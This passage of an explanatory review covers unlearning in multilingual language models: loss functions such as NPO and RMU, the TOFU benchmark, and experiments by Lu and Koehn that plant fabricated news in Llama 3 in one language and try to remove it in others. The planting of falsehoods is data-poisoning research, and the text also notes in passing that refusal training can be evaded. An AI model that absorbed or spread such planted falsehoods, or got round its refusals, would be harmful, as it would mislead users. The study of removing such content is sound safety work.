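# Unlearning in multilingual language models: which languages to cover, what data to use, and what it costs

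## Unlearning, and what changes when a model knows many languages

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on some chosen content. Researchers first studied it in image classifiers, mostly with privacy law in mind. Large language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers later applied unlearning to them because they memorise parts of their training text and can repeat those parts when a user asks.

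Privacy is still the usual reason to remove content from a model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers as an example of what a model can leak, and cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand deletion. It also cites copyright, since a model can reproduce passages of the Harry Potter novels. Developers may also want to remove dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can use them to measure whether unlearning removes that knowledge. Developers may also want to remove falsehoods, such as fabricated news, and removing these only in English can fail.

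These aims differ in how precisely we can specify what to remove. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) separates data unlearning from concept unlearning. Data unlearning targets particular records, such as the few documents that contain a person's address. Concept unlearning targets something diffuse, such as a stereotype or a body of dangerous instructions, which can't be specified by listing documents.

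The clean solution is to delete the unwanted text and retrain the model from scratch. Almost nobody can afford to do that for each request, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) notes that training costs keep rising. Cheaper methods only block the answers, but prompt filters become hard to manage as deletion requests accumulate, and attackers have found ways around refusal training. Neither method offers much protection once outsiders have the model's weights.

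### What counts as success

Unlearning starts with two sets of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, and the retain set holds examples of what the model must keep. Developers use the retain set during unlearning, for testing, or both.

Unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a reference model, which is a second model trained on everything except the forget set. Some papers call this the "retain model" or "oracle". A model that has never read about an author will still guess at her genre, and will sometimes guess right, so driving the right answer's probability to zero overshoots the target. Zhang and colleagues, among others, instead use "reference model" for the model as it was before unlearning, for which "starting model" is a less ambiguous name.

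### The standard objectives

Most methods continue training with an altered loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general recipe as a forget loss plus a retain loss, with a weight λ that sets how much the second counts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Write $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Ordinary training lowers $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which is small when the recorded answer is likely. **Gradient ascent** flips the sign on the forget set $F$, with $\mathbb{E}_F$ denoting the average over that set:

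$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This objective trains the model to make the right answer less and less likely. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, the loss can always fall further. Zhang and colleagues found that with this training the model soon lost all general ability and produced gibberish, a failure they called catastrophic collapse.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set $R$. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give it as

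$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(F) + L(R)$$

where $L$ is the average ordinary loss on each set. Suppose each set has one question with a one-token answer, and the model starts out giving both right answers a probability of 0.8. The table follows some invented later states, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of the forget answer | Probability of the retain answer | $L_{\text{diff}}$ | Loss with the retain term counted five times |
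|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 + 0.22 = 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −2.30 + 0.29 = −2.01 | −0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | −6.91 + 1.39 = −5.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.25 | −13.82 + 1.39 = −12.43 | −6.88 |

The second row is roughly what a developer would want. The third row has a lower plain loss, though, even though the model has mostly lost a fact it should keep. Counting the retain term five times makes the third row's loss higher than the second's, but the loss drops again once the forget probability falls to one in a million. A heavier retain term therefore delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Some studies also penalise the model for drifting from the starting model's predictions on text outside the forget set. This is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift.

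**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, puts a floor under the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here is the content to be removed. With $p_0$ for the starting model and β for a constant that sets the sharpness,

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

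The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and its updates weaken as the forget answer becomes less likely. Each example's gradient is its gradient under gradient ascent multiplied by $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta+p_0^\beta)$. With β = 1 and the numbers in the table, that multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.22 when the forget answer's probability has fallen to 0.1, and 0.0025 when it has fallen to 0.001. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

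Fan and colleagues objected to the comparison with the starting model. NPO measures progress as distance from where each fact began, so it spends effort on facts the model barely held and too little on those it had memorised firmly. The multiplier is also close to 1 for every example early on, which makes the first steps behave like gradient ascent. Their simplified version, **SimNPO**, drops $p_0$ and divides by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

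$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+p_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

(The full formula also has a margin term, normally set to zero.) Short answers, which NPO had trouble removing, now get more weight early in unlearning.

A different approach gives the model something to say instead. Maini and colleagues paired each forget question with one of a hundred variants of **"I don't know"** and trained on those pairs, $F_{\text{idk}}$, along with the retain set:

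$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(R) + L(F_{\text{idk}})$$

A DPO version trains the model to prefer the refusal $y^+$ to the true answer $y^-$, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+|x)}{p_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-|x)}{p_0(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training a model to refuse keeps its output readable, which matters for a product. But Zhang and colleagues found that such models also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions, and the reference model would not produce a refusal.

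**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, RMU, leaves the answers aside and works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the starting model. Then

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

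The first term pushes the activations for forget text towards a fixed random direction **u**, scaled by $c$ (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). The second, weighted by α, holds the activations for other text in place. In an earlier variant, Li and colleagues calculated the direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt that addressed the model as an expert in, say, penetration testing from those for a prompt that addressed it as a novice. RMU can also use a direction that isn't random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used one associated with truthfulness, and achieved unlearning while also improving scores on a truthfulness test. RMU can run on plain documents, such as the biology papers and code repositories Li and colleagues used, without question-and-answer pairs.

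### TOFU, the common test bed

With real data, nobody knows exactly which documents a model learned a given fact from, and building a true reference model requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Maini and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the facts. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 made-up authors, all written by GPT-4. In a first draft, most of the made-up authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "tides" in the title, so the team specified birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes in advance.

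A developer first fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small dataset) on all 200 authors, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent). The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Training it takes little enough compute to do every time, which explains much of TOFU's popularity.

Testing covers four sets of questions, which are progressively further from the removed content: the forgotten authors, the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The most informative score is the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. For the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, it compares "romance" and other wrong genres with "historical fiction". A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference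 model. The test's p-value is the forget quality, and Zhang and colleagues take anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the other three question sets, so one very bad score lowers the total sharply.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none worked well. Later methods did better. When Fan and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the authors, forget quality was 0.99 for SimNPO, 0.79 for NPO and practically zero for gradient difference. Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. Dorna and colleagues ran eight methods under equal tuning and combined forgetting, privacy and utility into one score. SimNPO scored 0.53 and RMU 0.52, close to the reference model's 0.58, but NPO scored only 0.15. They warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings,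 so NPO's fall from near the top reflects the scoring as much as the method.

Gradient difference came last in that comparison because it removed too much. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the reference model, so the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten authors showed that it had been altered.

TOFU leaves out much of what real unlearning involves. Its facts are new to the model, come from one narrow source and are learned in a brief round of fine-tuning, whereas a real person's details may be scattered across documents in the original training data. TOFU also supplies the forget set, and Maini and colleagues concede that finding it is half of the real problem. The benchmark was also only in English until other teams translated it.

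### Where a multilingual model keeps a fact

Suppose a model learned about Carmen Montenegro in English and can also converse in Turkish. English is the origin language, meaning the language in which the model learned the fact. A developer supplies forget examples in one or more removal languages, and any language tested without such examples is a held-out language. Transfer is the degree to which removing content in one language also removes it in another.

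How well unlearning transfers between languages depends on how the model stores the fact. It might store the fact in one internal form that all languages share. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that describes three stages: early layers process the words of a particular language, middle layers represent meaning in a space that languages share, and late layers convert the result back into words. If unlearning damages the shared form, examples in one language should be enough to remove the fact in all of them. But an update confined to the late layers could stop the model from stating the fact in English while still letting it answer a question in Turkish, and the paper's own measurements suggest that unlearning acts on the late layers.

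The model might instead store separate copies, one for each language it learned the fact in. Removing the English copy would then leave the Turkish one intact, and a developer would need forget examples for every copy. A mixture is also possible, with a partly shared representation and some language-specific routes to it. Unlearning would then transfer unevenly, and a developer would have to measure the transfer for each pair of languages.

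Teaching a model new facts in one language gives a first hint of how it stores them. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's authors in English alone and scored whether its answers matched the true ones in meaning. It scored 93 on English questions and between 10 and 15 on Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish ones, which on its own suggests separate storage. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) varied the languages of the question and the answer separately in three families of models, calling each pairing a route. Teaching raised the likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 on average when question and answer were both in the origin language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. So the model can retrieve the fact fairly often when the question is in another language, but has far more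 trouble when the answer must be in another language too. A mixture of the two simple accounts fits this pattern better than either does alone.

Training history matters here as much as architecture. Farashah and colleagues taught their model about the same authors in ten languages at once, which makes it more likely that the model stores a separate copy of each fact in each language. A fact taught only in English is less likely to produce a separate Turkish copy. The two designs therefore measure different things, even when both are called TOFU.

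### What a removal programme has to decide

When unlearning in a single language, a developer chooses a method and when to stop. With many languages, the developer must first decide which ones to supply forget examples in. Covering every language multiplies the translation work and, in Skow and colleagues' experiments, did more damage to what the model should keep. They therefore treat the number of removal languages as something to limit. English is the easy choice because the data exist, but there is no guarantee, based on the accounts of how models store knowledge, that it is the right one. Examples are hardest to get in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

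The examples may be translated by machine, translated by people, or originally written in the language. The unlearning method limits this choice, because training a model to answer "I don't know" requires questions, while RMU can use documents.

It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, and they found no pattern that would predict the best step. Skow and colleagues use a stopping rule based on residual access, which is the share of the likelihood gained in teaching that remains after unlearning, with the reference model as zero.

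$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the taught model gives the right answer a likelihood of 0.9, the reference model 0.1 and the unlearned model 0.3, residual access is 25 per cent. The unlearning runs end at the first checkpoint where removal averages at least 95 per cent across the removal languages and is at least 90 per cent in each. This rule doesn't cover held-out languages, so the checks have to include them, varying the question and answer languages separately and rewording the questions. The checks also have to test what the model was supposed to keep.

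## Planting false news in one language and trying to remove it

A developer who removes a falsehood in English and then checks only in English may not notice that it survives in other languages. In *Every Language Counts*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained copies of a model on false news in one language, tried to remove the falsehoods with examples in that language or in others, and then asked about them in nine languages. They concluded that the falsehoods are cleared from every language only when the forget examples are in both English and the language the false news was planted in. *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2025), the version published at the EMNLP conference, keeps the word "only" in its abstract. The experiment gives good reason to use both languages in a similar case, but it doesn't show that nothing else would work.

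### Nine contaminated models and a clean one

Lu and Koehn began with 100 real news articles and inserted a falsehood into a copy of each. One article described an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The false version adds a leaked report revealing that some of the works contain hidden messages meant to manipulate visitors, and keeps the rest of the story the same.

GPT-4 then rewrote each real article 100 times and each false one 20 times, changing the style and the order of the content. This gave 10,000 real texts and 2,000 false ones. The rewriting makes a model more likely to learn the claim itself and not just one wording of it. The NLLB-200 model translated the false texts into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

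Lu and Koehn trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They trained each copy on all the real texts in English, plus the false texts in one of the nine languages. They kept the real texts in English to imitate a developer whose filters catch false stories in English but miss them in other languages. They then trained each model briefly on 1,000 English questions and answers about the real stories. They left the false texts out of a tenth model's training data.

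That tenth model, the clean one, serves as the reference model. It gave almost no false answers, so the target for removal is close to zero, lower than in TOFU. The test questions are leading. The one about the exhibition, for example, asks what controversial discovery was made about some of the artworks, which could easily lead a model to invent one. Without the reference model, nobody could tell how many false answers came from the planted stories and how many from the phrasing of the questions.

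Lu and Koehn asked each model 100 questions about the real news and 100 about the falsehoods in each of the nine languages. GPT-4 rated the answers about real news from 1 to 10. For the other set, it judged whether each answer contained the planted falsehood, so the count of false answers runs from 0 to 100. Human evaluators rechecked ten answers for each pairing of model and question language, using translation tools and without seeing GPT-4's judgements. Lu and Koehn found no statistical difference between the human judgements and GPT-4's.

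### How far the falsehoods spread

The model repeated a falsehood most often when the question was in the language the falsehood was planted in, at least 60 times in 100. It also repeated falsehoods in languages where it had never read them. When the false stories and the question were both in high-resource languages, the count was often more than 40 in 100, so a story planted in German could surface in reply to a French question. English falsehoods spread the most widely, and the count roughly tracked how well the model handled the question language.

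Falsehoods planted in low-resource languages spread less, with counts typically a little above 20. The extreme case was Hausa, where the model trained on Hausa falsehoods repeated them 82 times when asked in Hausa and at most 11 times when asked in any other language. Lu and Koehn also state that falsehoods from every origin language appeared at least 20 times when the question was in English, which contradicts the Hausa result. The Hausa figure is more specific, so the general statement is probably imprecise.

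Low counts are hard to interpret. On real news, the models scored above 7 out of 10 in high-resource languages, but often not much above 4 in low-resource ones. A model that writes poor Armenian may have learned the falsehood but fail to express it clearly enough for GPT-4 to recognise. The four low-resource languages also differ from English in script, language family or both. Lu and Koehn report that falsehoods spread less into English from languages that are less similar to it. With only eight languages besides English, it is impossible to separate that effect from the effect of having little training text.

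### The removal runs

To remove the false news, Lu and Koehn used gradient difference, with new rewrites of the false articles as the forget set and new rewrites of the real ones as the retain set. The removal has to be fairly precise, because the model should forget the hidden messages but still know about the exhibition. In a TOFU run, the model has to forget everything about an author.

Lu and Koehn describe translating the forget set for the different trials but don't mention translating the retain set. If the retain texts stayed in English, a run on German falsehoods raised the likelihood of English news while lowering the likelihood of German text that mostly told the same true story. Making German news prose less likely in general would satisfy both parts of that objective. Some of the removal measured in German could therefore be damage to the model's German as a whole, which a run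 with a German retain set would test.

The rule for stopping is therefore important, and there are two versions of it. In the main account, a run ends once the quality score on real news has dropped by more than 20 per cent. An appendix has training end when perplexity reaches 150. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i|y_{<i})\right)$$

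where $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before token $i$. A perplexity of 150 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 150 equally likely ones. The ordinary Llama 3 Instruct scores between about 2 and 25 on the study's own texts. If the limit of 150 applies to similar text, it allows severe damage, and the appendix doesn't specify the text. The two accounts also give different amounts of data, 20 rewrites of each story in one and 10 in the other.

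Neither rule is strict. A model that writes nonsense gives no false answers, so it would score well if judged only by their number, and the 20 per cent rule lets a model lose up to a fifth of its answer quality before the run ends. The percentages in the table are changes in the number of false answers, for models that learned the false news in a language other than English. The last two columns leave out English and the origin language.

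| Language of the forget examples | Asked in English | Asked in the origin language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| Origin language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | rise | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half origin language | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

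When the falsehoods were planted in English, training on English examples removed 94 per cent of false answers, whatever the language of the question. When they were planted in other languages, English examples still removed nine in ten false answers to English questions. But if the false story came from Russian text, nearly half of the false answers to Russian questions remained, and further training didn't reduce them. A developer who tested the model only in English would miss these. Results were worst for Armenian questions, which in some cases drew more false answers than before.

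Removal in the origin language fails in English instead. The same developer, now working and checking in Russian, would see a 97 per cent fall, while people who ask in English would get the story slightly more often than at the start. Lu and Koehn found much the same result in a side experiment on the German model, where they tried five sizes of LoRA, the small set of added weights that training adjusts.

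### Twenty languages that made things worse

The third trial tests whether unlearning in enough languages at once makes a model forget the fact itself and not just its expression in each language. Lu and Koehn chose 20 languages outside the original nine, from Spanish and Japanese to Kabyle and Lingala. They translated each forget example into a randomly chosen one of these and doubled the number of examples.

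False answers became rarer in the three removal languages that were checked. Elsewhere they became more common, rising by 30 per cent in English and 117 per cent in the low-resource languages. The low-resource figure is higher partly because it starts from a lower base. If a model gave 15 false answers in a low-resource language and 40 in English, these increases would add about 18 and 12 answers, a modest difference. Still, a developer who translates data into 20 languages doesn't want false answers to increase in any language.

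Lu and Koehn argue that unlearning pushes the falsehood into other languages instead of erasing it. In their account, learning gradually converges on something coherent across languages, while unlearning diverges and quickly arrives at a shortcut. The shortcut stops the model from producing the falsehood in the languages used for training but leaves the rest of the network's knowledge in place. This would explain why the falsehood survives in the other languages, but not why it becomes more frequent there.

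Training on the retain examples may cause some of the increase. Every run trains the model further on the true versions of the same 100 stories. That could strengthen its recall of the stories in general, including the falsehood in any language that the forget examples don't reach. A run on the retain examples alone would separate the two explanations, but the four trials don't include one.

Another weakness is the small amount of data per language. Doubling the forget set and dividing it among 20 languages leaves each with a tenth of what a single language received in the other trials, or one or two texts per story. That was evidently enough to reduce false answers in the three languages checked. Because the trial combined more languages with less data for each, it is unclear whether using 20 languages with the full amount of data each would also have reached the other nine. Some of the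 20 are also very poorly supported, and a bad translation into Dyula or Kamba may not express the falsehood at all.

### Why English and the origin language do different work

To explain the opposite strengths of the first two trials, Lu and Koehn recorded which languages the models answered in before removal. An answer can mix languages, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. For questions about real news in high-resource languages, 89 per cent of answers contained English, 49 per cent contained the language of the question, and 3 per cent contained the language of the planted falsehoods. For questions in low-resource languages, the shares were 63, 45 and 19 per cent.

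For the falsehoods, the researchers looked only at answers that repeated the false claims. When the question was in a high-resource language, 62 per cent of these answers contained English and 30 per cent contained the origin language. They report that questions in low-resource languages were often answered in the origin language.

They infer that the model reaches the falsehood differently for the two groups of questions. For a question in French, it draws on knowledge that has already spread across languages and that it tends to express in English, so removing the English expression fixes the answer. A question in Urdu triggers something still tied to the original text, so removing that text fixes the answer.

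This is plausible, and some of the data fit it well. Removal in English cut false answers to high-resource questions by 63 per cent, close to the share that had contained English before removal. But 30 per cent of those answers contained the origin language, and removal in the origin language hardly changed them. The language of an answer before removal is therefore at best a rough guide to which examples will suppress it.

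The figures also reflect how Lu and Koehn built the models. They trained the models to answer questions using only English examples, which makes a model more likely to reply in English to a question in French. The false texts also included the rest of each true story in translation. This may be why 19 per cent of answers to questions asked in low-resource languages about real news contained text in the language of the false texts, even though the real articles were all in English.

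Lu and Koehn varied the language of the question but did not control the language of the answer. Their results for French questions therefore combine answers in French with answers in English, and Skow and colleagues later measured such pairings separately. The 63 per cent may consist largely of English answers that the model no longer gives. If a company trained its model to reply in the user's language, English examples might help its French users less than they did here.

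### Related languages as substitutes

A developer may have no usable examples in the origin language but plenty in a closely related one. Lu and Koehn tried unlearning with the related language instead for eight pairs, including Dutch in place of German, Spanish for French, Ukrainian for Russian and Somali for Hausa. They then used questions in the origin language to ask about the falsehoods.

Unlearning with Dutch examples removed 27 false answers to German questions, while unlearning with Hindi examples removed only 3 to Urdu questions. Each model started with at least 60 false answers in the language in which the false news was planted, so even the Dutch examples removed less than half. Examples in the original language removed 97 per cent. Using traditional Chinese examples in place of simplified Chinese ones clearly increased false answers in low-resource languages.

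The Urdu result is striking because spoken Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language. However, Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, so a model receives almost entirely different tokens. German and Dutch share both ancestry and an alphabet. Xiang and colleagues, who used invented authors instead of false news, found that removal transfers best between languages that share a script and a family, which agrees with the contrast between these two pairs. Some of the other pairs are weak tests of this idea, since Armenian and Greek belong to separate branches of Indo-European and use different alphabets, and Hausa and Somali are only distantly related.

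### Finding the origin language

Lu and Koehn knew the origin language in their experiment because they chose it. A developer who finds a deployed model repeating a false story usually doesn't know which language the story came from, and a method that requires the origin language is of little use until they find out.

Lu and Koehn propose using perplexity to detect which language a falsehood was planted in. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, and a model predicts text it has trained on better than text it hasn't. The developer therefore translates the falsehood into many languages and looks for one in which the perplexity is unusually low. Lu and Koehn tried three kinds of text: the false articles, questions and answers about the falsehoods, and the model's own false answers. The table gives the perplexity of the German and Armenian versions for an untouched Llama 3 Instruct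 and for the two contaminated models they tested.

| Text | Language of the text | Untouched model | Model with German falsehoods | Model with Armenian falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | German | 2.21 | 1.21 | 3.11 |
| False articles | Armenian | 3.43 | 3.72 | 1.09 |
| Questions and answers | German | 14.65 | 6.94 | 13.72 |
| Questions and answers | Armenian | 16.00 | 3.92 | 4.31 |
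| Model's false answers | German | 6.42 | 2.07 | 5.37 |
| Model's false answers | Armenian | 6.87 | 5.23 | 1.27 |

The model has come close to memorising the articles. Its perplexity on the Armenian text is 1.09, which means that it gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.92, compared with 0.29 for the untouched model.

The language with the lowest perplexity isn't necessarily the one in which the false news was planted. German already had the lowest perplexity of the nine languages on these articles in the untouched model, so a developer who picked the lowest score might identify German whichever language was used. The drop in perplexity from an uncontaminated model is more informative, but even that fails for the questions and answers. In the model with German falsehoods, perplexity halved on the German version but fell by three quarters on the Armenian version, which wrongly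 suggests that the falsehoods were planted in Armenian.

The third kind of text is the most practical because it doesn't require the original articles, and a developer who has those already knows what language they are in. A developer without them can collect the model's false answers, translate them, and compare the model's scores on each version with those of an older or unrelated model. This identified the right language in both cases, by a wide margin. But there were only two cases, and both models had trained on 20 rewrites of every false story. A falsehood that appeared a handful of times among trillions of tokens would affect the scores much less.

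When the detector is inconclusive, the developer can include several candidate languages. Lu and Koehn state that a mixture of languages also works, as long as it contains English and the origin language, but they give no figures for this. Each extra language also adds to the work of removal.

### Is the pair necessary?

The combined trial kept half of the forget examples in English and translated the rest into the origin language. False answers fell steadily in every question language until almost none remained. Lu and Koehn have shown that using English and the origin language together is enough to remove nearly all false answers for this model and this method, when the falsehood comes from one language and the questions are in the nine languages tested.

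The claim that *only* unlearning in both English and the origin language works needs more evidence. English alone failed, the origin language alone failed, and 20 languages that included neither failed badly, so a developer in this setting can't simply drop one of the two. But the trials never replaced one of them with another language. If what matters is covering both a high-resource and a low-resource language, English plus Urdu might have worked as well for a falsehood planted in German. For one planted in Armenian, French might have worked in place of English. The trials also didn't test the 20 languages plus English. These alternatives are more promising than the three that failed, so the claim would be better supported if they were tested and failed too.

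English may also have a special role here because of how Lu and Koehn built the experiment. Llama 3 was trained mostly on English text, and both the real news and the questions used to train the models to answer were in English, so English is the models' natural default language. In a model trained mainly on Chinese text, Chinese might take that role. The safer reading of the recommendation is to use the origin language together with whatever language the model tends to answer in.

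Real falsehoods also rarely stay in one language. Lu and Koehn acknowledge this and suggest that a story circulating in several languages can be treated as several separate cases. Their own results count against that, because trying to remove a falsehood in its origin language made it more frequent in English, and trying to remove it in 20 languages made it more frequent in others. If unlearning in one language affects the others, a developer can't assume that handling each case separately will remove the story from all of them.

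To measure how much general ability the models lost, Lu and Koehn used GSM, a set of school maths problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions, both translated with Google Translate. The models in the main experiment started from the pretrained version of Llama 3, which is hard to assess on tests like these, so Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and tested that instead. The scores therefore come from different models than the removal percentages do. A model that Meta had tuned thoroughly may well withstand unlearning better than one tuned on 1,000 questions about 100 news stories. The scoring also requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a correct number written in a different form gets no credit.

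### Later tests of the claim

Lu and Koehn released their code and data, so others could run the missing combinations at modest cost. The most similar later experiments use facts about invented people instead of false news, so they differ in task as well as in languages.

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) covers a case that *Learn and Unlearn* leaves open, in which a model has learned the same content in several languages. The developers supplied forget examples in English only. In one gradient ascent run, the score for what the model still reproduced, where 1 is everything, stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian, but it was also still 0.87 in English. Because the method had removed little in any language, the run is weaker evidence for barriers between languages, and so for the warning against English-only removal, than Lu and Koehn's experiment,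 which achieved a 90 per cent fall in English before they looked at other languages.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a closer counterpart to the 20-language trial, a "many-to-one" design in which the model unlearns in several languages together and then answers questions in a held-out language. If unlearning in many languages pushes content into the remaining ones, the effect should also appear in this design, which has neither the false-news setting nor the English-only real articles.

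Testing whether the origin language itself matters requires varying the languages of teaching and removal independently. Xiang and colleagues do this with parallel questions about the same authors in five languages. They can teach a fact in Turkish, remove it in Russian and ask about it in German, so they can compare removal in the origin language with removal in another language using the same content.

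## Removing a fact in one language and asking in another

To measure how much removing a fact in one language affects answers in others, researchers can remove the same facts in each language in turn and then ask about them in every language. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each removal language and a column for each question language. The diagonal cells, where the two languages are the same, show whether removal worked, and the other cells show transfer. Every cell in a row would show the same fall in accuracy if the model kept each fact in one form shared by all languages, while only the diagonal cell would show a fall if it kept a separate copy for each language.

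Two studies have filled in such matrices using translations of TOFU, and both removed two of its 200 invented authors. Farashah and colleagues taught the model every fact in all ten of their languages, while Xiang and colleagues mostly taught each fact in just one.

### Facts taught in ten languages at once

Farashah and colleagues worked with Aya-Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. Their languages were English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They removed the two authors in one language at a time, using gradient difference, gradient difference with KL regularisation, and NPO. Each cell of their matrices is a ratio:

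$$\text{cell}(A,B)=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned in }A}(B)}{p_{\text{taught}}(B)}$$

Here $p(B)$ is the average probability per token that the model assigns to the right answers in language $B$. A cell of 1 means that removal in $A$ left $p(B)$ unchanged, and a cell near 0 means that the right answers in $B$ have become very unlikely.

| Removal language → question language | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with KL | NPO |
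|---|---|---|---|
| Same language (average of 10 cells) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Different language (average of 90 cells) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| English → French | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| English → Korean | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| English → Hindi | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian → English | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Farsi → Arabic | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that removal stays mostly within the removal language. That describes NPO well, but NPO also removed less in that language. Their full results show that after NPO removal in English, the correct English answers still had a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.09 in the reference model. The two versions of gradient difference reduced that probability to zero, below the reference model's. All three methods ran for five epochs (passes through the data), so the matrices compare them at different stages of removal.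 If NPO had run until it matched the reference model, the removal might have spread further to other languages.

Gradient difference with KL fits the conclusion least well. With this method, languages without forget examples lost more than half of the probability on average. Removal in Indonesian lowered the probability in both English and French to 0.06, slightly below the reference model, so it transferred completely for those two pairs.

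The three matrices correlate with one another at between 0.77 and 0.92, which Farashah and colleagues take as evidence that transfer hardly depends on the method. But a correlation only measures whether the same cells are high and low in both matrices. The methods agree on which languages affect each other but differ widely in how much of a fact survives in a given language, such as French.

Hindi looks like the most isolated language, partly because the reference model already gives the right Hindi answers a probability of 0.31. Residual access corrects for this by treating the reference model's probability as the zero point. After removal in English with gradient difference, residual access is 82 per cent in Hindi and 16 per cent in French. Hindi therefore retains far more than French, though the plain ratio of 0.88 exaggerates how much.

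The average of 0.64 is also easy to misread because it is a per-token figure. If the probability per token of a ten-token answer falls from 0.98 to 0.63, a ratio of 0.64, the probability of the whole answer falls from about 0.82 to about 0.01. The drop might be spread across all ten tokens, or it might be concentrated in the one that states the fact. Telling these cases apart requires reading the model's answers.

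The published examples show that removal can be uneven even across facts about one person. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the removed authors, was born in Kuwait City and won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After removal in English with gradient difference, the model's answers in French gave his birthplace as Paris but still named the right prize. An average of 0.25 in French can therefore include some facts that remain intact and others that don't.

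Most of the transfer was specific to the content that the researchers meant to remove, though some could be general damage to the model's French. When removal in English cut the French ratio for the forgotten authors to 0.25, the ratio for the other 198 authors was still 0.90.

### Facts taught in one language

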